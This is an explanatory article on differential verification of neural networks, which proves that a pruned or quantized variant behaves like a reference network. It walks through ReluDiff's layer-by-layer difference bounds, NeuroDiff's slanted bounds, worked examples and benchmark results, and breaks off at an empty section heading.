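# Differential verification of neural networks: when a reference network speeds up the checking of a modified one, and when it does not

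## What a verifier proves, and why comparing two networks is hard

Differential verification is a method for proving that two similar neural networks behave alike. The first is the reference network, which someone has already verified or has other reasons to trust. The second, the variant, is the same network after an engineer has pruned it (removed weights or whole neurons), quantized it (stored its weights in fewer bits) or retrained it, often to fit it onto small or slow hardware. Any of these changes can alter the outputs, so a proof about the reference network does not cover the variant. Verifying the variant from scratch ignores its similarity to the reference network. Differential verification uses that similarity by bounding, at every layer, the difference between each neuron and its counterpart.

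Engineers who compress a network mostly check the result by measuring its accuracy on test data. As Paulsen, Wang and Wang pointed out in *ReluDiff* (2020), test accuracy proves nothing about inputs outside the test set.

### ReLU networks and proofs over a region

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks, which alternate affine steps with ReLU (rectified linear unit) steps. An affine step takes the vector x from the previous layer and computes z = Wx + b, a weighted sum for each neuron plus a constant. A ReLU step then computes ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces every negative entry of z with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. All the difficulty comes from the ReLUs, because without them the network would be a single affine function, and finding its largest value over a box of inputs would be simple arithmetic.

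A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a property of the outputs, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms of program verification, calling the region a precondition and the property a postcondition. A typical region is the set of all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and a typical property is that the network still classifies them as a car. Testing individual inputs cannot prove the property, because the region contains infinitely many. The verifier instead analyzes the whole region at once and computes a set that is certain to contain every output the network can produce from it. If every output in that set satisfies the property, the property holds for the whole region.

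The computed set may also contain outputs that the network can't produce, and this excess is called the over-approximation error. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, calls a verifier sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does, and complete if, given enough time, it also settles every problem correctly. Fast verifiers tend to be sound but incomplete. They never prove a false property, but they do raise false alarms, because the computed set can include forbidden outputs even when the network can't produce them. Greater precision takes more time, and the field still compares general verifiers on scalability and speed, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) did in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

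### Three ways to bound a neuron

A toy network can show the main techniques. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its two hidden neurons are p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its output is y = p − q. The exact range of y is [0, 2].

**Interval bounds** keep only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Here p lies in [0, 2] and q in [0, 1], so y lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. The lower end is too low by 1 because the calculation combines the smallest p with the largest q, and no single input produces both.

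**Symbolic bounds** keep each neuron's value as a formula in the inputs for as long as possible. Before the ReLUs, the two neurons hold x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If a later step adds those two values, the formulas combine to 2x₁, whose range is exactly [0, 2], where intervals would give [0, 2] + [−1, 1] = [−1, 3]. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so its ReLU leaves the formula unchanged. But x₁ − x₂ can have either sign, which makes q an unstable neuron. Over this region, its ReLU is neither always zero nor always the identity, so no single affine formula describes it. ReluVal, an early symbolic tool for single networks, replaces the formula with the plain interval [0, 1], and the bound on y is then [−1, 2] again.

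**Zonotopes** lose less precision at this point. A zonotope describes a set of values as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms, each ranging independently over [−1, 1]. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces the idea to Girard's 2005 work on hybrid systems, and its first use on neural networks to Gehr and colleagues in 2018. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) writes an input between l and u as (u + l)/2 + e(u − l)/2, which here gives x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) starts its worked example from the same box. Affine steps are exact on zonotopes and only require multiplying and adding the coefficients.

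For an unstable neuron whose input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, set λ = u/(u − l). The graph of ReLU(z) over that range lies entirely between the parallel lines λz and λz − λl. The zonotope takes the line halfway between them and adds a fresh noise term, just large enough to reach both. In the toy network l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5, and

q = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25 + 0.25e₃ = 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃.

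Subtracting this from p gives y = 0.75 + 0.25e₁ + 0.75e₂ − 0.25e₃. The range of a zonotope is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute coefficients, so y lies in [−0.5, 2], which halves the error. (Taken alone, q looks worse than before. The zonotope allows it values down to −0.5, and no ReLU outputs a negative number. But it keeps the link between q and the inputs, and one layer later that link matters more.)

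### Splitting, and what it costs

Suppose we want to prove that y ≥ −0.1. This is true, but all three methods fail to prove it. The remedy is to split the problem into cases.

A verifier can split on the neuron. If q's ReLU is on, then x₁ ≥ x₂ and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. If it is off, y = x₁ + x₂. Both formulas are exact and range over [0, 2], and the proof is finished after two subproblems.

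One can instead split the input region. Cutting x₁ at 0.5 raises the zonotope's lower bound on y from −0.5 to about −0.33, which is still not enough. The neuron q remains unstable in both halves because it switches along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, and it is unstable in every box the diagonal passes through, however small. So the error shrinks with each cut but never reaches zero. This is consistent with two statements in the literature that may seem to conflict. Paulsen and colleagues cite the result that finitely many input splits can make interval analysis of a ReLU network as accurate as one likes, while Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) concede in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that their tool VeryDiff, which only splits along input axes, can't guarantee completeness.

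The systematic version of all this is branch and bound. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the usual loop:

1. Run the fast, approximate verifier on the problem. If it succeeds, that problem is done.
2. If it raises an alarm, feed the suspected counterexample to the actual network. If the network really violates the property there, stop and report it.
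3. Otherwise the alarm was false. Split the problem in two and return to the start with each half.

How much a split tightens the bound depends heavily on which input is split. Paulsen and colleagues give the example ReLU(5x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂), with x₁ in [1, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Interval analysis bounds it by [4, 17]. Splitting x₁ in half leaves that bound unchanged, because the neuron that x₁ feeds is already stable. Splitting x₂ at zero gives the exact range, [5, 16].

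Total running time roughly follows the number of subproblems, according to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), and that number can grow exponentially whether the verifier splits on ReLUs or on inputs. A network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N combinations of on and off, as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes. With input splitting, the growth depends on the number of inputs. ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks often used in this literature, has 5 inputs, so halving each input's range once produces 32 boxes. Images in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, and halving each pixel's range once would produce about 10^236 boxes.

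That is why verifiers for images mostly split neurons. Input splitting is still useful on small inputs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that a smaller input box makes it easy to tighten the bounds at every layer, whereas splitting a neuron may not tighten the bounds at the layers before it.

### What it means for two networks to agree

The literature mostly uses two definitions of agreement, and *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) presents both. Here f is the reference network, f′ is the variant and X is the input region.

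- **ε-equivalence:** ‖f′(x) − f(x)‖ < ε for every x in X. With the maximum norm, this means that no output moves by ε or more.
- **Top-1 equivalence:** f and f′ give their highest score to the same class for every x in X.

Neither implies the other. If the reference scores two classes at 0.51 and 0.49 and the variant scores them at 0.49 and 0.51, the outputs differ by only 0.02 and the decision flips. If the scores go from (10, 0) to (100, 0), the decision stands and the outputs are 90 apart. So ε-equivalence suits networks whose output is a quantity, and Top-1 equivalence suits classifiers. (A relaxed version, confidence-based equivalence, asks for the same class only where the reference network's confidence is at least some threshold δ.)

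Both definitions set a condition that every input must meet. Li, Song and Li (2026) object in *SimCert* that ε-equivalence therefore does not distinguish a variant that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%. They instead certify the proportion of inputs on which the networks agree. This seems reasonable for many products, but it is a weaker guarantee and offers little assurance if an adversary picks the inputs.

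Deciding either property is coNP-complete, so every known algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. Teuber and colleagues proved this for ε-equivalence in 2021 and for Top-1 equivalence, which had remained open, in 2024. The 2024 proof starts from single-network verification, the problem of deciding whether some input satisfies a list of strict constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. It constructs one network that always scores class 1 above class 2, and another that scores class 1 at d and class 2 at −d, where d is the largest violation among the constraints. Since d is negative exactly when the input satisfies every constraint, the two networks disagree only on the solutions of the original problem, and on all of them. Any algorithm that decides Top-1 equivalence can therefore also solve single-network verification, which was already known to be hard.

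In the other direction, a disagreement always has short evidence. Someone who claims one can list which ReLUs are on and which are off. That turns both networks into affine functions, and linear programming then finds the offending input quickly. (The original proof for ε-equivalence had the claimant name the input itself, which leaves a gap. The 2024 paper explains how to repair it with the same list of ReLU states.)

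*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that even deciding whether two networks compute exactly the same function is coNP-complete once they have two hidden layers, though it takes only polynomial time with one. These are worst-case results about arbitrary pairs, so a method could still be fast when the two sets of weights are close. Differential verification rests on the assumption that such pairs are easier.

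### Why subtracting two separate analyses fails

Bounding two networks separately and subtracting the bounds can greatly overestimate the difference between them. Paulsen and colleagues show this with a very simple example. The reference is f(x) = 2.1x, and the variant rounds the weight to give f′(x) = 2x, with x in [−1, 1]. The reference ranges over [−2.1, 2.1] and the variant over [−2, 2], so subtracting the intervals gives [−4.1, 4.1]. The true difference is −0.1x, which stays within [−0.1, 0.1]. The subtracted interval is 41 times too wide because it allows the reference to receive x = −1 while the variant receives x = 1.

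Symbolic bounds fix this completely. Keep both formulas, subtract them, and −0.1x drops out.

With a ReLU added to each, the networks become f(x) = ReLU(2.1x) and f′(x) = ReLU(2x). Both neurons are unstable, so a tool in the style of ReluVal replaces their formulas with the intervals [0, 2.1] and [0, 2], and computes a range of [−2.1, 2] for the variant minus the reference. (Paulsen and colleagues subtract in the other order and get [−2, 2.1].) The true range is [−0.1, 0]. The computed range is much wider because the formulas were the only record that both networks receive the same x.

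Zonotopes help here, but not enough to give a tight bound. The recipe from the toy network gives 1.05x + 0.525 + 0.525e₁ for the reference and x + 0.5 + 0.5e₂ for the variant. Subtracting the first from the second gives −0.05x − 0.025 − 0.525e₁ + 0.5e₂. The x terms nearly cancel, but the sizes of the noise terms add up because each analysis introduced its own, with no information about how the two are related. The resulting bound is [−1.1, 1.05], still more than twenty times as wide as the true range. Almost all of that width is approximation error, and a deep network adds more of it at every layer with unstable neurons.

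Splitting the input range at x = 0 gives the exact range of the difference in this example. Below zero both networks output 0, and above zero the difference is −0.1x, so the union is [−0.1, 0]. But a real network has many inputs and many unstable neurons, so it could need many splits, and a verifier should not need to split to find that two nearly identical neurons have nearly identical outputs.

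### Product networks

A less naive approach is to combine both networks into one larger network, called a product network, with a final layer that computes f′(x) − f(x). An ordinary verifier can then check it like any other network. This construction guarantees that both halves receive the same input, and a complete verifier will in principle get the right answer eventually.

In 2020, Paulsen and colleagues compared a network with two inputs and two small hidden layers to a variant with its weights rounded to whole numbers. Computing intervals for each network separately gave a difference bound about 49 wide, and ReluVal's symbolic analysis only narrowed it to about 40. They then tried a test that sounds easy, comparing a network with itself, where the difference is zero everywhere. ReluVal ran for several hours without proving that the difference was small, and DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier,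 couldn't prove it at all. ReluDiff, the first tool to track differences, proved it in less than a second.

General verifiers have improved since. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues ran one of them, the branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN, on product networks. It proved many equivalences, so the encoding works, but it was much slower than a tool built to compare two networks.

Comparing two networks is hard partly because their similarity makes splitting worse. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(2.1x − 1) and its counterpart computes ReLU(2x − 1). The first switches on at x ≈ 0.476 and the second at x = 0.5. A verifier that splits on both gets a separate subproblem for the narrow range in between, where both outputs are at or near zero. Teuber and colleagues, whose 2021 method splits both networks exactly, report that near-identical ReLUs can double the work and that these tiny regions cause numerical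 trouble for linear-programming solvers. They recommend ReluDiff's approach instead when the weights have only been truncated from 32 to 16 bits.

Difference tracking relies on knowing which neuron in one network corresponds to which in the other, and a product network does not record this. Difference tracking also requires every neuron to have a counterpart. Pruning whole neurons violates this requirement, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation of most earlier differential tools. An easy fix is to pad the thinner layer with dummy neurons that always output zero, and both SimCert and VeryDiff can do this.

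### Three things to do with a reference network

People who use a reference network to verify a variant can have different goals, and a speedup for one goal may not carry over to the others.

**Proving that the variant behaves like the reference.** The goal here is to prove ε-equivalence or Top-1 equivalence itself. The result is only as good as the reference network, since the variant may share the reference's mistakes. The proof can also fail for a harmless reason, because a variant that corrects one of the reference's errors is not equivalent to it under these definitions.

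A proof about the reference can carry over to the variant. Suppose a verifier has proved that the reference classifies every input in a region correctly, with the correct class scoring at least 0.5 above the runner-up. If a difference bound shows that no output differs between the two networks by more than 0.2 anywhere in the region, the correct class's score falls by at most 0.2 and any other class's score rises by at most 0.2. The margin in the variant is therefore at least 0.1, so the variant is correct there too. In general, the proven margin has to exceed twice the difference bound. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) applies the same argument in the other direction, verifying a small pruned network and transferring the result to the large original.

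A verifier can reuse work from the reference network's proof when it checks the modified network. That work includes the useful splits found by branch and bound and the bounds computed for intermediate neurons. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the search, and other methods reuse the intermediate bounds. These methods prove the original property directly for the modified network and don't need to bound the difference between the two networks' outputs. If the networks are less alike than expected, the proof takes longer but is still valid. For example, *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses the sets of conflicting constraints found in an earlier proof. Most of those sets still held in quantized networks, but pruning disturbed the similarity between neurons more, and the search needed more computation.

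## ReluDiff: carrying the difference through the layers

ReluDiff, a tool published by Paulsen and colleagues in 2020, bounds the difference between two networks directly, starting at the first layer. For each pair of corresponding neurons, it computes three ranges: the reference neuron's values, the variant neuron's values, and the variant's value minus the reference's. The first two come from the same symbolic interval analysis that ReluVal applies to single networks. The third, the difference bound, starts at zero because both networks receive the same input.

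The user supplies the two networks, a box of inputs and a tolerance ε. A forward pass carries the three ranges from the inputs to the output, and if the final difference bound lies within [−ε, ε], the proof is finished. If it doesn't, ReluDiff runs both networks on a fixed number of sample inputs and stops if their outputs differ by more than ε on any sample. Otherwise, it uses a backward pass to choose which input's range to split, then repeats the forward pass on each half. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

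### The affine step

Consider a single edge between two layers. It has weight w in the reference and w′ in the variant, and the neurons it starts from output a and a′. The edge therefore contributes wa to the next neuron in the reference and w′a′ in the variant. Adding and subtracting w′a splits the difference between those contributions into two parts:

w′a′ − wa = (w′a′ − w′a) + (w′a − wa) = w′(a′ − a) + (w′ − w)a.

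The first part is the difference already built up, multiplied by the variant's weight. The second is the difference this edge adds, which is the change in its weight multiplied by the reference neuron's value. ReluDiff has ranges for a′ − a and for a, so it can bound both parts. Summing these bounds over all incoming edges bounds the difference just before the next ReLU.

This rule helps predict when the method should work. If the networks have agreed closely so far, the first part is small. If the weight has changed by a small percentage, the second part is the same percentage of wa, so it still grows with a. Pruning the edge sets w′ to zero, so the first part vanishes and the second becomes −wa, the loss of everything the edge used to contribute. Each later layer multiplies an early difference by its own weights, so the difference can grow with depth. Teuber and colleagues use the same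 decomposition in VeryDiff, with the roles of the two networks exchanged and an extra term for changes in the constants (the biases).

Paulsen and colleagues illustrate the method on the small two-input network mentioned earlier, whose variant has its weights rounded to whole numbers. Here x₁ lies in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5], and each hidden layer has two neurons. In the first hidden layer, rounding changes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ to 2x₁ − 2x₂, and 1.1x₁ + x₂ to x₁ + x₂. There is no earlier difference to carry forward, so only the weight changes count:

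- First neuron: 0.1 · [4, 6] + 0.1 · [1, 5] = [0.5, 1.1].
- Second neuron: −0.1 · [4, 6] = [−0.6, −0.4].

Both ranges are exact.

### The ReLU step

Over a given region, a ReLU is either active (its input is never negative), inactive (its input is never positive) or unstable. A pair of neurons can therefore be in nine combinations of states. Let n be the input to the reference's ReLU, with range [l, u], and n′ the input to the variant's, with range [l′, u′]. Let d = n′ − n, and let [d₁, d₂] be the bound on d from the affine step. The difference after the ReLUs is then:

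| | Variant inactive | Variant active | Variant unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference inactive** | 0 | n′ | [0, u′] |
| **Reference active** | −n | d | [max(−u, d₁), max(−l, d₂)] |
| **Reference unstable** | [−u, 0] | [min(l′, d₁), min(u′, d₂)] | [max(−u, d₁), min(u′, d₂)], widened or cut as explained below |

In four of the nine cells, both neurons are stable. The difference is then 0, n′, −n or d, and ReluDiff can keep it as a formula in the inputs without losing precision. When one neuron is inactive and the other unstable, the inactive one outputs zero, so the difference comes entirely from the unstable one.

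The gain over ordinary interval analysis comes in the three remaining cells. Take an active reference neuron paired with an unstable variant neuron. The reference's ReLU changes nothing, so the reference outputs n. The variant receives n + d and outputs ReLU(n + d), which makes the difference ReLU(n + d) − n. If n + d is at least zero, the ReLU leaves it alone, n cancels, and the difference is d. If n + d is negative, the variant outputs zero and the difference is −n. But n + d ≥ 0 is the same condition as d ≥ −n, so in both situations the difference is whichever of the two is larger:

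ReLU(n + d) − n = max(−n, d).

Putting in the ranges of n and d gives the bound in the table.

Suppose the reference neuron's input lies in [0.2, 5] and d lies in [−0.5, 0.3]. The variant's input then lies in [−0.3, 5.3]. Subtracting the two output ranges gives [0, 5.3] − [0.2, 5] = [−5, 5.1]. The rule gives [max(−5, −0.5), max(−0.2, 0.3)] = [−0.5, 0.3], so the ReLU adds no width to the difference interval. When the reference neuron is unstable and the variant neuron is active, the same reasoning gives min(n′, d).

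When both neurons are unstable, the paper's proof goes through several subcases, but a shorter argument gives the same result. When the input to a ReLU rises, its output never falls and rises by at most the same amount. So the difference after the ReLUs lies between 0 and d. The lower bound is therefore 0 if d can't be negative, and the upper bound is 0 if d can't be positive. The difference also can't exceed the variant's largest output, u′, or fall below −u.

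The published algorithm is a little weaker than this. When d can have either sign, it uses u′ as the upper end even if d₂ is far smaller. According to a footnote, Paulsen and colleagues had not yet proved the tighter bound when they submitted the paper, and an appendix now contains the proof. In the earlier example of ReLU(2.1x) and ReLU(2x) with x in [−1, 1], d lies in [−0.1, 0.1], and the published algorithm bounds the difference by [−0.1, 2]. The tighter version gives [−0.1, 0.1], close to the true range of [−0.1, 0]. Presumably the paper's experiments used the weaker bound, so they may understate what the method can do.

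### The two-input example, continued

In the rounded-network example, the first hidden neuron's input ranges over [−2.9, 9.3] in the reference and [−2, 10] in the variant, so the neuron is unstable in both. But the variant's input is always larger by 0.5 to 1.1, as computed in the affine step, so the difference after the ReLUs lies in [0, 1.1], which is the exact range. Subtracting the two output intervals would have given [−9.3, 10]. The second hidden neuron is active in both networks, so its difference stays at [−0.6, −0.4].

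Now suppose an edge leaves the first neuron with weight 2.1 in the reference and 2 in the variant. The affine rule bounds the difference in what it contributes by

2 · [0, 1.1] + (−0.1) · [0, 9.3] = [−0.93, 2.2].

Separate intervals would give [−19.53, 20]. The true range is [0, 2.11], so ReluDiff's result is still an over-approximation. At the lower end, the error comes from the affine step. The lower bound of −0.93 would require the reference neuron to output 9.3 while the variant neuron outputs the same value. But the reference neuron only reaches 9.3 at x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 1, where the variant's output is 0.7 higher. ReluDiff had already replaced the reference neuron's output and the difference between the neurons with plain intervals, because the neurons were unstable, and this lost the relation between the two quantities.

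For the whole network, Paulsen and colleagues report these bounds on the output difference:

- Separate bounds, subtracted: [−25.76, 22.93].
- Symbolic bounds on a product network: [−21.36, 19.13].
- ReluDiff, after one forward pass: [−0.53, 6.81].

(The formulas printed in the paper don't quite lead to the first two. For the variant minus the reference, they give about [−25.1, 27.7] and [−19.1, 21.7]. ReluDiff's bound is more than five times narrower either way.)

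ReluDiff's main weakness is that it replaces formulas with intervals at unstable neurons. If two difference formulas both contain 0.1x₁, those terms can cancel in a later layer, but the widths of two intervals can only add up. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) attributes an "error-explosion" to this replacement and uses slanted bounds that keep part of the formula.

### Choosing which input to split

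ReluVal, which verifies single networks, splits the input that most influences the output. This is the wrong criterion for comparing two networks, because an input can have a large effect on both outputs and almost none on the difference between them.

ReluDiff therefore estimates how strongly each input affects the difference. During the forward pass, it records whether each ReLU is active, inactive or unstable. An active ReLU has slope 1, an inactive one has slope 0, and an unstable one can have either, so it gets the interval [0, 1]. The backward pass starts from the output layer's weights and works towards the inputs. At each ReLU, it sets the gradient to zero if the neuron is inactive and widens the gradient's interval to include zero if it is unstable. It then multiplies by the weights of the layer below. The result is an interval for the slope of the output with respect to each input.

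ReluDiff does this for both networks and subtracts the results, because the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives. It then multiplies each input's gradient difference by the width of that input's range and splits the input with the largest product. Without the width, it might split an input that has a steep effect but hardly any room to vary.

In the paper's example, x₁ has a range 1.5 wide and x₂ has a range 1 wide. The reference's gradient is 1.1 for x₁ and in [−0.5, 0] for x₂. ReluVal's scores are 1.5 · 1.1 = 1.65 and 1 · 0.5 = 0.5, so it would split x₁. But the variant's gradient is 1.2 for x₁ and can go down to −1 for x₂. The two networks' gradients differ by 0.1 for x₁ and by up to 1 for x₂, which gives scores of 0.15 and 1, so ReluDiff splits x₂.

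This step computes the gradient intervals of the two networks separately and then subtracts them, which is the naive comparison that the forward pass avoids. If an unstable neuron makes the gradient interval [−0.5, 0] in both networks, subtraction gives [−0.5, 0.5] even when the networks are identical. But a poor estimate here affects only the choice of split, so it can slow the verification but can't make a proof wrong.

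### The test on two identical networks

ReluDiff took under a second to pass the test of comparing a network with itself, which ReluVal and DeepPoly failed. The rules above explain why ReluDiff passes. Every weight change is zero, so the second part of the affine rule vanishes on every edge. The first part also vanishes because the difference starts at zero and stays zero through each ReLU. Each neuron is in the same state as its counterpart, and all three matching states (both inactive, both active, both unstable) preserve a difference of zero. The output bound is therefore zero after one forward pass, without splitting, regardless of the network's depth or how many neurons are unstable.

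Comparing a network with itself is a useful check on the other tools. If a verifier can't prove that the difference is exactly zero, the over-approximation error in its answer has nothing to do with how the networks differ. But nobody needs a proof that a network equals itself, and the test is as favourable to ReluDiff as a test can be.

### Cutting weights from 32 to 16 bits

For the main experiments, Paulsen and colleagues truncated the weights of 49 networks from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers. Forty-five were ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 hidden neurons. Three classified MNIST digits. One of these had 3 hidden layers of 100 neurons, another had 2 of 512, and the third had 4 of 1,024. The last of the 49 networks had one hidden layer of 500 neurons and recognized human activities, such as walking or sitting, from 561 statistics computed from a smartphone's motion-sensor data.

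The tolerance ε was 0.05 for ACAS Xu, whose scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5. It was 1 for MNIST, with scores typically between −10 and 10, and 0.25 for activity recognition, with scores between −20 and 20. ReluDiff checked only the score of one target class in each query, which is weaker than checking full ε-equivalence. ReluVal and DeepPoly ran on product networks, and every tool had a time limit of 30 minutes per query.

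For the MNIST networks, the input regions came from 100 test images. In the whole-image queries, every pixel could change by up to 3 of its 255 grey levels. In the three-pixel queries, three random pixels could take any value and the others stayed fixed. The activity-recognition queries let every input move by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows how many queries each tool proved.

| Queries | Total | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
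|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| MNIST, three pixels, all networks | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| MNIST, whole image, 3 × 100 | 100 | 100 | 47 | 34 |
| MNIST, whole image, 2 × 512 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, whole image, 4 × 1,024 | 100 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Activity recognition | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 842 | 745 | 413 | 322 |

ACAS Xu property 4, a standard input region that the experiment applied to 42 of the networks, shows most clearly where the speedup comes from. ReluDiff proved all 42 in about 47 seconds, while ReluVal took more than six hours and proved 34. ReluDiff needed about 66,000 subregions and ReluVal more than 66 million, because ReluDiff could stop after an average of about 14 successive splits and ReluVal needed about 29. Dividing the times by these counts suggests that tracking the difference made each subregion take roughly twice as long. ReluDiff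 was still faster overall because its tighter bounds reduced the number of subregions about a thousandfold.

When the tighter bounds don't save many splits, the speedup mostly disappears. On ACAS Xu property 10, ReluDiff took 31 seconds and ReluVal took 53. On the three-pixel queries for the smallest MNIST network, ReluDiff took 24 seconds in total and ReluVal took 33. Neither tool could prove ACAS Xu properties 7, 8 and 12 within the time limit. The reported speedup for properties 1 and 2 combined is only 1.7, but that number is hard to interpret because most of both totals is time spent on queries that hit the 30-minute limit. ReluDiff left 17 of those 45 queries undecided, and ReluVal left 38.

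ReluDiff itself struggled on the largest MNIST network, where it proved only 22 of the 100 whole-image queries. The 78 failures account for nearly all of the running time, and the 22 successes took less than a minute each on average. The method seems to succeed either early or not at all, as one would expect with 784 inputs, because halving one pixel's range leaves the other 783 unchanged and so does little to tighten the bound. Network size can't be the whole explanation, because ReluDiff proved all 100 three-pixel queries on the same network in under five minutes in total. Paulsen and colleagues say they designed the method for control networks with few inputs, and they leave open whether splitting single inputs works well elsewhere.

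Even on this network, though, ReluDiff's bounds after the first forward pass were nearly 100 times tighter than ReluVal's and about 10 times tighter than DeepPoly's. DeepPoly approximates a single unstable ReLU better than ReluDiff does, using slanted lines where ReluDiff uses constants. ReluDiff's advantage over DeepPoly must therefore come from tracking the difference.

These results are strong evidence for the method only on very similar networks. Truncating weights to the standard 16-bit format keeps 11 significant bits, so it changes each weight by less than about 0.1%, except for extremely small weights. Pruning and retraining can change weights far more. The verifiers it was compared with were also single-network verifiers from 2018 and 2019, and later ones handle product networks much better.

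### Rounding errors when the network runs

Floating-point arithmetic rounds almost every result, so a verifier that ignored rounding could compute a bound that is slightly too narrow and "prove" something false. ReluDiff prevents this with outward rounding, which always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The final interval is then certain to contain the true difference between the two networks when both are computed without rounding.

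A deployed network also rounds when it multiplies or adds, so its actual output can fall outside an interval that is correct for exact arithmetic. Teuber and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that rounding the bounds outward does not account for these errors. They add that none of the equivalence verifiers then available came with a principled argument for floating-point soundness, and that many general verifiers have the same problem. For this reason, they left the 16-bit networks out of their evaluation.

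How much this matters depends on what the hardware does with the 16-bit weights. Some systems only store weights in 16 bits and still calculate in 32. Each operation then introduces a relative error of at most about 0.000006%, which is thousands of times smaller than the change that truncation can make to a weight. ReluDiff's result isn't strictly a proof about such a system, but the error it leaves out is likely to be tiny compared with a tolerance like 0.05.

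If the hardware also calculates in 16 bits, the objection is serious. Each operation can then introduce a relative error of up to about 0.05%, the same order of magnitude as the change from truncating the weights. A neuron in the largest MNIST network adds up as many as 1,024 products, with rounding at each step. ReluDiff would account for the truncated weights but not for these rounding errors, which could be just as large. The gap between the real difference and ε may be large enough to absorb them, but the proof doesn't show this.

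A proof for such a variant has to treat the rounding as part of what the variant computes. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) goes some way toward this by bounding the difference for networks that quantize both their weights and their activations (the values that neurons pass on). It first tracks the difference layer by layer, much as ReluDiff does. If that fails to prove the error bound, it encodes the question as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

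## NeuroDiff and DiffRNN: tighter approximations and other activation functions

ReluDiff loses most of its precision at unstable neurons, where it replaces a formula in the inputs with two constants. NeuroDiff, which Paulsen and colleagues published later in 2020, keeps a formula at those neurons too. It can also represent the difference at a hidden neuron with a new variable, so that errors cancel in later layers. DiffRNN, published the same year by an overlapping group, extends difference tracking to networks that use sigmoid or tanh instead of ReLU, and to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time.

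### Slanted bounds on the difference

Let n be the input to the reference's ReLU and n + d the input to the variant's. NeuroDiff has to bound z = ReLU(n + d) − ReLU(n). As shown for ReluDiff, z always lies between 0 and d, that is, between min(0, d) and max(0, d). Both of those functions bend at d = 0, and only affine formulas pass through the next layer exactly, so NeuroDiff needs straight lines. If d ranges over [d₁, d₂] with d₁ < 0 < d₂, it joins the endpoints:

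- z ≤ d₂(d − d₁)/(d₂ − d₁), which rises from 0 to d₂.
- z ≥ −d₁(d − d₂)/(d₂ − d₁), which rises from d₁ to 0.

If d can't change sign, the bounds are simply 0 and d. (In general d has separate lower and upper formulas, and each gets its own line.)

ReluDiff's bounds are constants, at best d₁ and d₂, so the gap between them is d₂ − d₁ everywhere. The slanted lines are half as far apart on average, and they also contain d, which is itself a formula in the inputs.

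NeuroDiff's approximation is tighter still when one of the two neurons is always active. If the variant's neuron is always active, z equals min(n′, d), which is never more than d, so the upper formula passes through the ReLU unchanged. If the reference's neuron is always active, the lower formula passes through unchanged.

Paulsen and colleagues work through a small network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−2, 2] and whose variant has its weights rounded to whole numbers. The first hidden neuron receives 1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂ in the reference and 2x₁ − 2x₂ in the variant. So d = 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, which ranges over [−0.4, 0.4]. ReluDiff's bound on z is [−0.4, 0.4]. NeuroDiff's is

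0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ − 0.2 ≤ z ≤ 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ + 0.2.

(One passage in the paper prints the upper line's slope as 0.5, but the formula gives 0.05.) Over the whole region these lines also reach −0.4 and 0.4, so NeuroDiff seems to gain nothing at this neuron, but the benefit comes one layer later.

One edge leaving this neuron has weight 2.1 in the reference and 2 in the variant. By the affine rule, it contributes 2z − 0.1·ReLU(n) to the next difference. With ReluDiff's constants, that is 2·[−0.4, 0.4] − 0.1·[0, 7.6] = [−1.56, 0.8]. NeuroDiff also bounds the reference neuron's output with slanted lines, using the method of the single-network verifier Neurify. The output then lies between 0.95x₁ − 0.95x₂ and the same formula plus 3.8. The input terms are 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ from 2z and −0.095x₁ + 0.095x₂ from −0.1·ReLU(n), so they nearly cancel. The contribution lies in [−0.80, 0.42], which is about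 half as wide as ReluDiff's interval but still much wider than the true range of [0, 0.04]. Almost all of the remaining width comes from the constants 0.2 and 3.8, which don't cancel.

### Variables for hidden neurons

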